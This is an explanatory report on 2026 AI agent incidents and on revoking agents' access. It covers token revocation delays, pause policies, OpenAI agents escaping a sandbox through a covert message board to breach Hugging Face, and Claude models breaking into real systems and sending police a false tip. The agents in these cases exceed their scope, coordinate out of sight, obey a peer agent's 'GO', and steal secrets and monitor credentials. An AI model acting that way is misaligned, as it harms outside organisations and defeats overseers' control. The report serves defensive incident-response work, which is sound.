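Who acted is often easier to establish than why. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI incidents, rates its confidence in each separately. For Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, it assigns high confidence to the finding that the agents carried out the actions but only medium confidence to the explanation, which Anthropic revised between July and September. For the unmonitored Anthropic agent that deleted computing jobs, its confidence is medium for the action and low for the explanation.

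If the company can't tell whether its invoice agent was manipulated or misaligned, it can guard against both before it restores the agent's access. It would remove the suspicious content, replace the model or limit it to payments into established accounts, and have a person approve every change of bank details.

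## Revoking an agent's access

The quickest way to stop the invoice agent is to end its process, the program running on the company's server. But payments it has already scheduled would still go out the next morning, and anyone with a copy of its access token could keep using it. Many servers also restart a program automatically when it stops.

### What the operator has to withdraw

| What to withdraw | What happens if it stays | How to withdraw it |
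|---|---|---|
| The running process | The agent keeps acting | Copy its memory and files, end it, and turn off automatic restarts |
| Tokens | A script, another agent or a thief can use them | Revoke them and block new ones |
| Queued jobs | Scheduled payments go out without the agent | Hold everything it scheduled since the first suspicious action |
| Sub-agents | They continue with their own tokens | Trace which agent started which, and stop each one |
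| Accounts and keys the agent created | An agent can use them to get back in | Search the logs of every system for them, and delete them |

Accounts and keys are the easiest forms of access to miss. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July 2026, but that did not keep them out. When it cleaned up its research environment on 20 July, staff shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 software repositories they had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created.

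On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key left over from the earlier activity and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. Revoking tokens one at a time can't stop an agent that can sign new ones. The operator has to replace the signing key, which also cancels every legitimate token signed with the old one.

### Waiting for a token to expire

Many online services issue tokens under a standard called OAuth, often in pairs. The agent presents an access token with each call, and when that token expires, the harness uses a refresh token to get another. The payment system can check an access token without contacting the sign-in service that issued it, because the token contains its permissions, expiry time and signature. This check is fast, but it doesn't detect whether someone has revoked the token.

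If the company disables the invoice agent's account at the sign-in service, the harness can't get another access token, but the current one works until it expires. In Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, that can take up to 90 minutes, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026). According to Microsoft, Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects, may take up to an hour to respond when someone deletes a user's account. If tokens last an hour and the company cuts off the agent at a random moment, the average delay is half an hour.

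Shorter token lifetimes would reduce the delay, but Microsoft tried them and found they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) counts a token as short-lived if it lasts no more than 60 minutes, which is long enough for the invoice agent to schedule 40 payments.

### Revocation requests and introspection

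*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request that tells the sign-in service to cancel a token immediately, although the cancellation may take time to reach all the service's servers. The operator should cancel the refresh token, because a service that can revoke access tokens should then cancel the related access tokens too. If the operator cancels only the access token, the service may leave the refresh token valid, and the harness can use it to get a new access token.

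The revocation service returns the same success code whether it has cancelled the token or received an invalid one, so a mistyped token looks like a successful revocation. The service also accepts a request only from the client it issued the token to, so a security team without the agent's own credentials needs an administrator of the sign-in service to cut off access.

A successful request to revoke a token updates only the sign-in service. To stop payments immediately, the payment system has to check with the sign-in service that each token is still active. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this. The payment system may store the results to save time, but a revoked token then works until the stored result expires, so storing results for five minutes can delay the stop by up to five minutes.

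Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems can avoid this delay by storing no answers. The invoice agent makes only about 160 calls an hour, so checking every one would add very little load. The load is much higher for a service the size of Microsoft's. Insinuator reports that Entra ID supports neither revocation requests nor introspection, and that Microsoft considers an extra check on every call too expensive.

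### Pushed signals

The sign-in service can instead notify other systems when something changes. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define a set of messages for this purpose, which cover "human or robotic users". The standard is usually called CAEP. In simplified form, a message about the invoice agent might be:

```
from:      company sign-in service
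subject:   invoice-agent-03
event:     session revoked
time:      2026-11-12 11:20:00 UTC
reason:    payments to unconfirmed accounts
```

The payment system checks the message's signature and then refuses the agent's token, even if the token hasn't expired. Other messages report that a credential or permission has changed, or that the agent's risk level is now low, medium or high.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow the receiving system to collect CAEP messages at intervals instead of having them pushed to it. Collection is the default if the system doesn't specify a method. A payment system that checks for messages every ten minutes could receive the message ten minutes after the agent has lost its access.

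Microsoft's version usually takes effect within minutes, though Microsoft warns that it can take up to 15. Insinuator measured the delay for user accounts by triggering an event, such as a password reset, and repeating a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams usually took 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, which programs use to access Microsoft 365 data, took from a few seconds to several minutes. These figures are rough because Insinuator measured each combination of service and event only three times.

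The larger problem is that few services support these signals. Insinuator examined tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services and found support in 33. The software that requests a token must also request one that works with the signals, and some of Microsoft's own programs regularly didn't. Operators can check the sign-in logs to see which kind of token each sign-in used.

Support for continuous access evaluation is narrower still for the nonhuman accounts that agents use. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests to Graph and excludes accounts whose credentials Microsoft manages automatically. Where it works, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) notes that it avoids a wait of 60 or 90 minutes for access to end. But in a test described in michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous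 access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, a token still worked almost a day after the tester had deleted the application's account.

A missed signal can be worse than having no signals, because Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours when it relies on signals to end access. Only 7 of the 33 services in Insinuator's sample issued such long-lived tokens, and administrators can restore the usual lifetime by setting how often users must sign in.

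### Registry notices and the gateway

Sharif's AEBA draft proposes a central trust registry that publishes a signed notice once someone has confirmed that an agent is misbehaving. The notice lists the agent's key, the reason for the revocation, when it takes effect, and its scope, which can be a single type of event. Revoking a parent agent also revokes every agent descended from it, so the notice covers sub-agents that cancelling a single token would miss.

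The revocation notice has no effect until other systems look it up. Sharif lets them rely on stored copies up to 24 hours old for highly critical work and up to seven days old for everything else. The draft lists only four reasons for revocation: a stolen key, malicious behaviour, a policy violation and retirement. It doesn't list suspicion, so an operator would need another way to stop an agent while investigating.

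If the company's own gateway holds the invoice agent's tokens, an administrator can stop the gateway from forwarding the agent's calls within seconds. The tokens remain valid, but the agent never had them, so it can't use them directly. This doesn't help if a thief has copied a token from the gateway or the agent has found another route to the payment system.

The company can measure the real delay in a drill. It would revoke a test agent's access and repeat a harmless call to each system until the system refuses it, much as Insinuator did.

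### How much an agent can do before it stops

Revocation is only the last of three delays:

actions after the first bad one = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke)

Suppose an agent takes one action a second. The monitor needs 5 minutes to detect the problem, staff need 30 minutes to decide what to do, and the token takes 60 minutes to expire:

60 actions a minute × (5 + 30 + 60) minutes = 5,700 actions

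A pushed signal that takes one minute reduces this to 2,160. The table shows the results for other delays, with the same detection and decision times. The five-minute storage time is an invented example, and the other delays are described above.

| How access ends | Time to revoke | Actions after the first bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed signal to a fast service | 40 seconds | 2,140 |
| Introspection, with answers stored for five minutes | 5 minutes | 2,400 |
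| Pushed signal with the longest delay Microsoft mentions | 15 minutes | 3,000 |
| Ordinary token expires | 60 minutes | 5,700 |
| Registry notice, with a copy 24 hours old | 24 hours | 88,500 |
| Long-lived token expires after a missed signal | 28 hours | 102,900 |

Once revocation takes a minute, the human decision accounts for 30 of the 36 minutes. Revoking access in ten seconds instead of a minute would prevent only 50 more actions, but deciding in 5 minutes instead of 30 would prevent 1,500. If a program made the decision immediately, the agent would take 360 actions in total. The UK AI Security Institute contained an incident with one of its agents fairly quickly, in about an hour, but at this rate an agent could take 3,600 actions in that time.

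The invoice agent is much slower. At 40 payments an hour, it would make about 63 more payments in 95 minutes and 24 in 36 minutes. If all eleven copies had the same fault and the company stopped them together after 36 minutes, they would make 264 more payments. Faster revocation would hardly matter if the company reviewed the agent's payments only overnight, because the agent could finish the day's work before anyone noticed.

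The formula counts every action, harmful or not, and doesn't measure how serious the harm is. Later actions may be worse than the first. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make it worse with further actions based on it.

### Limiting an agent without stopping it

The operator can often reduce the agent's access while staff investigate. The table compares four responses for the invoice agent.

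| Response | What the agent can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Read emails, invoices and supplier records | It can still collect confidential data |
| Confirmation for sensitive actions | Pay established accounts, and propose other actions to a person | People may approve requests without checking them |
| Pause | Nothing until someone resumes it | Its tokens still work for anyone who has a copy |
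| Full revocation | Nothing that needs its credentials | Work may fail halfway, and restoring access takes time |

The right restriction depends on the suspected harm. If the invoice agent may be paying the wrong accounts, read-only access prevents new payments and still lets it read invoices. But read-only access wouldn't stop it from leaking supplier records. Requiring confirmation for payments to new accounts would let it continue most of its ordinary work, but someone has to check each request properly, which users of OpenAI's coding agent didn't always do.

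Reducing an agent's permissions can take longer than revoking its access completely. CAEP includes a message for changed permissions, which in one of Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's examples appears to give an administrator a read-only role. But Microsoft warns that changes to access policies or group membership can take up to a day to reach its services, and recommends revoking the user's sessions when a change has to apply immediately. An operator who needs to restrict an agent immediately may therefore have to revoke all its access and then issue a new token with fewer permissions.

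### The cost of stopping an innocent agent

If an agent loses its access halfway through a task, it may be unclear which steps it completed. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* warns that a long-running operation, such as collecting account records, fails if a revocation signal arrives before it finishes. The invoice agent might schedule a payment and lose access before marking the invoice as paid. Whoever takes over could then pay the supplier twice. The company can prevent this by giving each invoice a unique payment reference and having the payment system reject duplicates.

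Restoring access takes time too. Microsoft says SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise a re-enabled account, and Exchange typically takes 35 to 40. A false alarm that staff resolve in five minutes could therefore keep an agent out of its email for about 45 minutes.

These costs help to determine which stops should be automatic. The threshold for blocking a single action, c ÷ (L + c), also works here, with c as the cost of stopping an innocent agent and L as the loss from letting a harmful one continue. Suppose a 30-minute pause costs the company $50, full revocation costs $2,000 in repairs and delays, and a harmful agent would divert $10,000 while staff decided what to do:

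pause if the probability exceeds 50 ÷ 10,050 = 0.5 per cent

revoke if the probability exceeds 2,000 ÷ 12,000 = 17 per cent

By this rule, a monitor whose alerts are right only 0.9 per cent of the time could justify an automatic pause. But if that monitor flags 1 per cent of harmless calls, it will pause the invoice agent about eight times a day. At 30 minutes each, the pauses would take up four hours of the agent's five-hour day, and the company would lose far more than $50 per pause. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would cause less than one false pause a day.

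A sensible policy would pause the invoice agent automatically on fairly strong evidence and have a person decide whether to revoke its access. Very strong evidence, such as the use of a decoy key, may justify automatic revocation, though an innocent agent lost its access this way in one of Ghifiardi's experiments. The company should decide in advance what happens if nobody answers an alert, because a pause that ends by itself would let a harmful agent resume.

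### OpenAI's rules for pausing

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set time limits for the human part of its response. It aims for its chain-of-thought monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

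The last rule matters most because it limits the decision time and specifies what to do when the evidence is unclear. Staff don't need to prove that an agent is misaligned before they pause it. However, if the notification and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, an agent taking one action a second would take 3,600 actions before the pause began.

The rule also depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI is working on a system to end an evaluation automatically if the paged staff don't respond within a short period. It is also developing tools to simultaneously stop all evaluations of a particular type, or all those that use a particular kind of agent.

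These rules suit research, where a false alarm mainly delays an experiment. A company that applied them to its only invoice agent would stop paying suppliers whenever staff couldn't resolve an alert in half an hour. It could instead first hold only changes to bank details and payments to new accounts, and pause the agent if the evidence became stronger.

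## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In the seven weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff noticed its agents misbehaving on three occasions. The only interruption to the agents' work lasted about two days. OpenAI's technical report dates most events to the minute, so readers can see what each signal showed and how people responded.

### The exercise

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the tasks without the safety classifiers it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant it to work alone. But all the agents could fetch software from a shared package server, Artifactory, which had internet access.

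An internal research model, trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the rest. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers outside the exercise and asking one another for help.

OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

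(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47

OpenAI could have identified these tasks in advance and given the agents working on them the closest monitoring. Because the agents' task was hacking, a monitor would have had to detect that they were attacking the wrong systems, rather than flag all hacking as abnormal.

### What staff saw and what they decided

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | What the agents did next |
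|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not learn what it meant | Took control of the package server on 26 June |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, traced to ExploitGym | Let the run continue | Ran their own programs on the server, which failed on 4 July |
| 5 July | An alert after the failure, and signs of a takeover | Revoked credentials, rebuilt the server, resumed evaluations on 7 July | Reached the internet on 8 July and entered Hugging Face on 11 July |
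| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related calls | Began to stop the evaluation five and a half hours later | Gained administrator access to a research cluster before the runs stopped |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face | |

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found the notes and added their own. They used the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing software and didn't exploit any weakness, so a permission check would not have stopped them. Comparing activity on the server with a baseline of normal use might have exposed them, since agents that only needed to download packages were writing messages to it.

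OpenAI doesn't say what the team that saw this activity in late May did with the information. Forty days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered.

The alert of 27 June came from a security tool that detected a port sweep, a series of attempts to find out which services on a network respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

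OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Port sweeps are routine in hacking, so the staff may have thought this one was part of the exercise. But agents had taken control of the package server the evening before and created two administrator accounts within 25 minutes. Anyone who checked the server's accounts would probably have found the new ones.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June the monitoring worked and the diagnosis was largely right, but OpenAI made the wrong decision. Stopping one evaluation for a day would have done OpenAI little harm compared with what followed.

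Before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives with concerns about how the company monitored its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the executives added no security measures and replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so that the models could be released on time.

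### The repair that left the cause in place

By early July the agents were using the package server so heavily that it stopped working. After an alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, and software repositories and add-on programs that the agents had installed. The responders took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running less than six hours after opening the incident. OpenAI also reported the weakness to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

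This closed the route the agents had used and removed the shared credential from new work, which would have been a good response to an outside attacker. But no outside attacker was directing the agents. When the evaluations resumed on 7 July, the agents still had impossible tasks and were still as willing to look elsewhere for answers. One of them reached the internet again 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

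The rebuild also erased the message board, the most obvious sign of what the agents had been doing, from the live server. The messages survived in the stored copy. If the people handling the incident had understood them, they might have realised that the problem was more than a faulty server.

### Eleven days without an alert

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. A new message board appeared on 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had found it and posted over a thousand messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board were about Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, which jointly investigated the agents' behaviour, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board by 13 July and that about 700 took part in the attack.

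OpenAI reports no alert from this activity until 19 July. On 9 July its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it through the package server. Such blocked attempts should be rare enough to investigate, but OpenAI doesn't mention anyone doing so.

The agents suspected that Hugging Face stored material related to their tasks. They collected passwords and access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and at 04:38 UTC on 11 July they extracted confidential data from one of the company's production servers. They ran their first commands there at 16:07. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They eventually ran commands on 41 of the company's server processes and copied four private code repositories.

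According to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which were apparently related to the exercise.

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the text that counted as a correct answer, but wrongly believed the grader would check how they had obtained it.

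Many agents described the attack plainly in their reasoning. One noted that its actions were "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. Another paused because its instructions covered only the assigned target, then continued after a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated this message as authorisation, although the second agent had no authority to approve the attack. Others refused to join. One wrote that what it saw on the board was "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

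A reviewer who read almost any of these passages would have known that something was badly wrong, but OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises how OpenAI reacted. That fits the events of May and June well, but it fits the eleven days from 8 July less well because responders had no alert to react to. Better decisions in June might have prevented the attack, but once it began, OpenAI also needed a monitor that covered it.

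### The alert that led to the discovery

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face partly because a later attack triggered an alert. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual calls to the systems that manage identities and permissions, made under roles that belonged to the package server. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and some of them ran a model that had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack.

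Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of a server and created another administrator account. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved its assigned task in the intended way.

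On the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, the agents took about 320 recorded actions an hour. At that pace, they could have taken about 1,800 actions between the alert and the first shutdown. This is far fewer than one action a second, but it was fast enough for the agents to read many secrets.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), this is how OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package server, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI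 even without the alert of 19 July.

### What OpenAI had to undo

On 5 July, responders had one compromised server to repair. This time, they removed the agents' six groups of programs, 311 message repositories and 22 administrator accounts. They also wiped and reinstalled the servers they knew the agents had compromised, and began to rebuild the cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from the sandboxes. It later removed the package server from that environment.

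Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which had been handling a small amount of work and was missing from the earlier count.

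That was ten days after the alert. An operator can stop every copy of a model only if it has a complete list of where the model runs, and a little-used version is easy to leave off. The list is much easier to make before an incident than during one, while also removing administrator accounts.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Unlike OpenAI, Hugging Face didn't have to decide whether the agents were just doing their job, because no outsider should have been running commands inside its production systems. The hard part for its staff was finding the important events among thousands of minor ones.

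Hugging Face collects security data from several sources, and a language model sorts the alerts to separate likely attacks from the daily noise. The company reports that it detected the intrusion when this system connected several signals. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that the route that worked was hidden among thousands of failed attempts, while the agents kept trying new routes.

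The daily figures come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. They include actions on an outside machine that Hugging Face could reconstruct only later.

| Date | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base outside it |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between clusters |
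| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data and cleaning up |

The day before the break-in had one of the lowest activity counts, so an alarm based on volume alone would have gone off too late.

According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the system connected the signals but underestimated how serious the combined evidence was, and it didn't page the on-call staff. The account from noze instead attributes the delay to a failure to connect the signals. ZenML's version fits better with Hugging Face's statement that correlating the signals revealed the intrusion. According to both accounts, the alert should have had a higher priority.

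Hugging Face's security team closed the entry point the agents had used and cut off network access. The agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about 46 hours after they ran their first commands on the company's servers. So Hugging Face ended the intrusion six days before OpenAI's decisive alert, without knowing where the agents came from.

Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages someone within minutes on any day. It has also added alerts for tokens that appear in unexpected places.

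Hugging Face's staff first gave the attack records to commercial language models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Other companies should plan for this problem. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. The model also helped to decode hidden data. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets the agents took, and the company needed the rest to know which credentials to replace.

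### OpenAI's tests with hindsight

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But the claim, like Anthropic's about its new blocking monitors, concerns an incident the developer had already studied.

For its review of past runs, OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. OpenAI doesn't make clear how much of that improvement is in the system it describes as currently deployed. If much of it is, the system was partly tested on the same incident used to improve it.

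OpenAI gives no false positive rate for the claim. If the rate were 1 per cent per run, a hacking exercise with 20,000 well-behaved agents would produce 200 false alerts. False alerts would have mattered much less during the attack, because hundreds of agents were misbehaving at once.

A day's warning would have come too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. A page exactly 24 hours before the first breach of Hugging Face would have reached staff at 04:38 UTC on 10 July. By then, agents had had internet access for two days, and 20 hours had passed since they ran code in the customer's application. OpenAI's wording allows for an earlier page, but doesn't establish that the monitor would have protected the customer.

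Paging staff would not have guaranteed that anyone stopped the agents, either. The staff on duty on 27 June had an alert and a largely correct explanation, but they let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause activity unless they can show that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have made more difference that day than a better monitor.

The second claim is that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested in preliminary experiments. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs it tested or how it chose them. The experiments used old records, so they don't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. These agents had been trained to persist, and they had already found another route when one was blocked.

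The number of agents makes it harder to rely on blocking. Suppose 50 agents attempt the same dangerous step and the reviewer stops 95 per cent of attempts, with independent errors. The chance that at least one agent succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92 per cent

That agent could then share what it found with the others, as the agents did with the Hugging Face credentials. But a large group is also easier to notice, because it gives a weak monitor many chances to flag something, as a long harmful run does. A fairly weak monitor that can halt the whole evaluation may therefore be more useful against a large group of agents than a much stronger one that can only block individual actions.

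OpenAI's review of its training records suggests that it could have found the problem even earlier. During one training run for the main research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply. A monitor that counted unauthorised messages without assessing their severity would have missed this increase. The model also probed the surrounding computer systems more often as training went on, and some attempts earned it a reward.

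## What transcript searches and network monitoring found at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar. By the next day, it had found three cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed, the earliest from April.

### Anthropic's search for outside access

All three cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, they reached a database holding several hundred rows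 of live data.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three cases on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. At first it could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

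The earliest case happened in April and went unnoticed for at least 85 days, counting from April 30. The search took about a day, so nearly all of the delay came before the search began.

The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, led to a break-in.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of finished transcripts. It doesn't say how large the sample was. If it was 10 per cent, there was a 53 per cent chance that it included none of the six runs:

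0.9⁶ = 0.53

A much simpler check, an alert for any connection to an outside system, could have caught these cases early. The exercises should have had no internet connection, so any such connection was evidence of a fault, whatever the model intended. In the case involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model reached the internet at about action 30 and published a malicious software package at about action 1,400. Staff alerted at the first connection would have had more than 1,300 actions in which to end the run before the package was published.

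PyPI, the public index where the model published the package, automatically removed it within about an hour. Fifteen systems had already installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that examine new packages. The removal limited the damage, but it didn't lead anyone to Anthropic.

### The batch it missed and the wider scan

Anthropic had so many transcripts, and wanted to disclose the incidents so quickly, that it relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look for the relevant records. This search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent review. One of the missing runs contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026 and which had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

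A better monitor would not have helped with the missing runs, because the search never examined them. The share of harmful runs that a staged search finds depends on what it covers as well as on how well each stage works:

share found = share covered × share the first stage passes on × share the second stage recognises

If these are 95, 95 and 90 per cent, the search finds 81 per cent of harmful runs.

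After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, sub-agents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Filtering for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, left 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known cases again and no others of similar or worse severity.

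Searching in stages makes such a large scan affordable, but the second stage can't have been very thorough. METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents used roughly $300 of model access per transcript. At that price, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts would have cost about $2.8 billion.

Each stage could also miss some harms. The first stage would miss an agent that damaged only internal systems, and could miss a script that contacted an outside computer without printing the address. In the second stage, Claude might have accepted an agent's claim that its target was simulated, as Anthropic's offline monitor did with Mythos 5.

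Finding all four known cases again is only weak evidence that the scan would find unknown ones. A search with a 47 per cent chance of detecting each case would find all four about one time in twenty. The known cases were also fairly easy to spot, since each run contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

A separate review of recent internal evaluations found less serious problems. Anthropic reports that models had exploited several mistakes staff had made in configuring their sandboxes, but this did not compromise any outside system.

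Besides building its blocking classifier, Anthropic set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These organisations should cut off internet access by default, verify this before every evaluation and confirm that the task can be solved. They should also use a monitor that is given the limits of the exercise and ends any run that breaks them.

The prompt should state those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies when the configuration is wrong, and it gives a monitor a clear rule to check. If a claim is false, as it was here, the model may treat real systems as part of the simulation.

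### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's task was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

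Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything and making destructive submissions, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A program that enforced only these rules would probably have let the tip through, because deciding whether a false tip is destructive takes judgement.

Network monitoring wouldn't have helped much either. The test required the live web, so a connection to a police website looked like any other visit. A monitor that read the message could have detected that a language model was claiming to be a witness. Anthropic could also have let the model read pages freely but held each submission until a monitor had checked it.

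The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

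The criticism is reasonable even though the tip did little harm. The spam filter kept it from investigators, and Anthropic had no part in that. If the tip had reached a detective, nobody would have corrected it for more than eleven weeks.

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also covers cases in which Claude ran commands on outside servers or worked around restrictions on data and tools. Some involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies, so Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic considers all these cases significantly less severe than the four break-ins. The scan of 481 million transcripts could therefore have covered the tip even though Anthropic reported no further cases of similar severity.

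Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This doesn't explain the tip well, because no restriction blocked the model. It seems more likely that the model didn't consider what submitting the form would do.

Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. Without that access, the evaluations can't show how a model behaves on real websites.

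### The UK AI Security Institute's network alert

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its incident much sooner. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the evaluation tested seven models on two simulated networks, and the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs.

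| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

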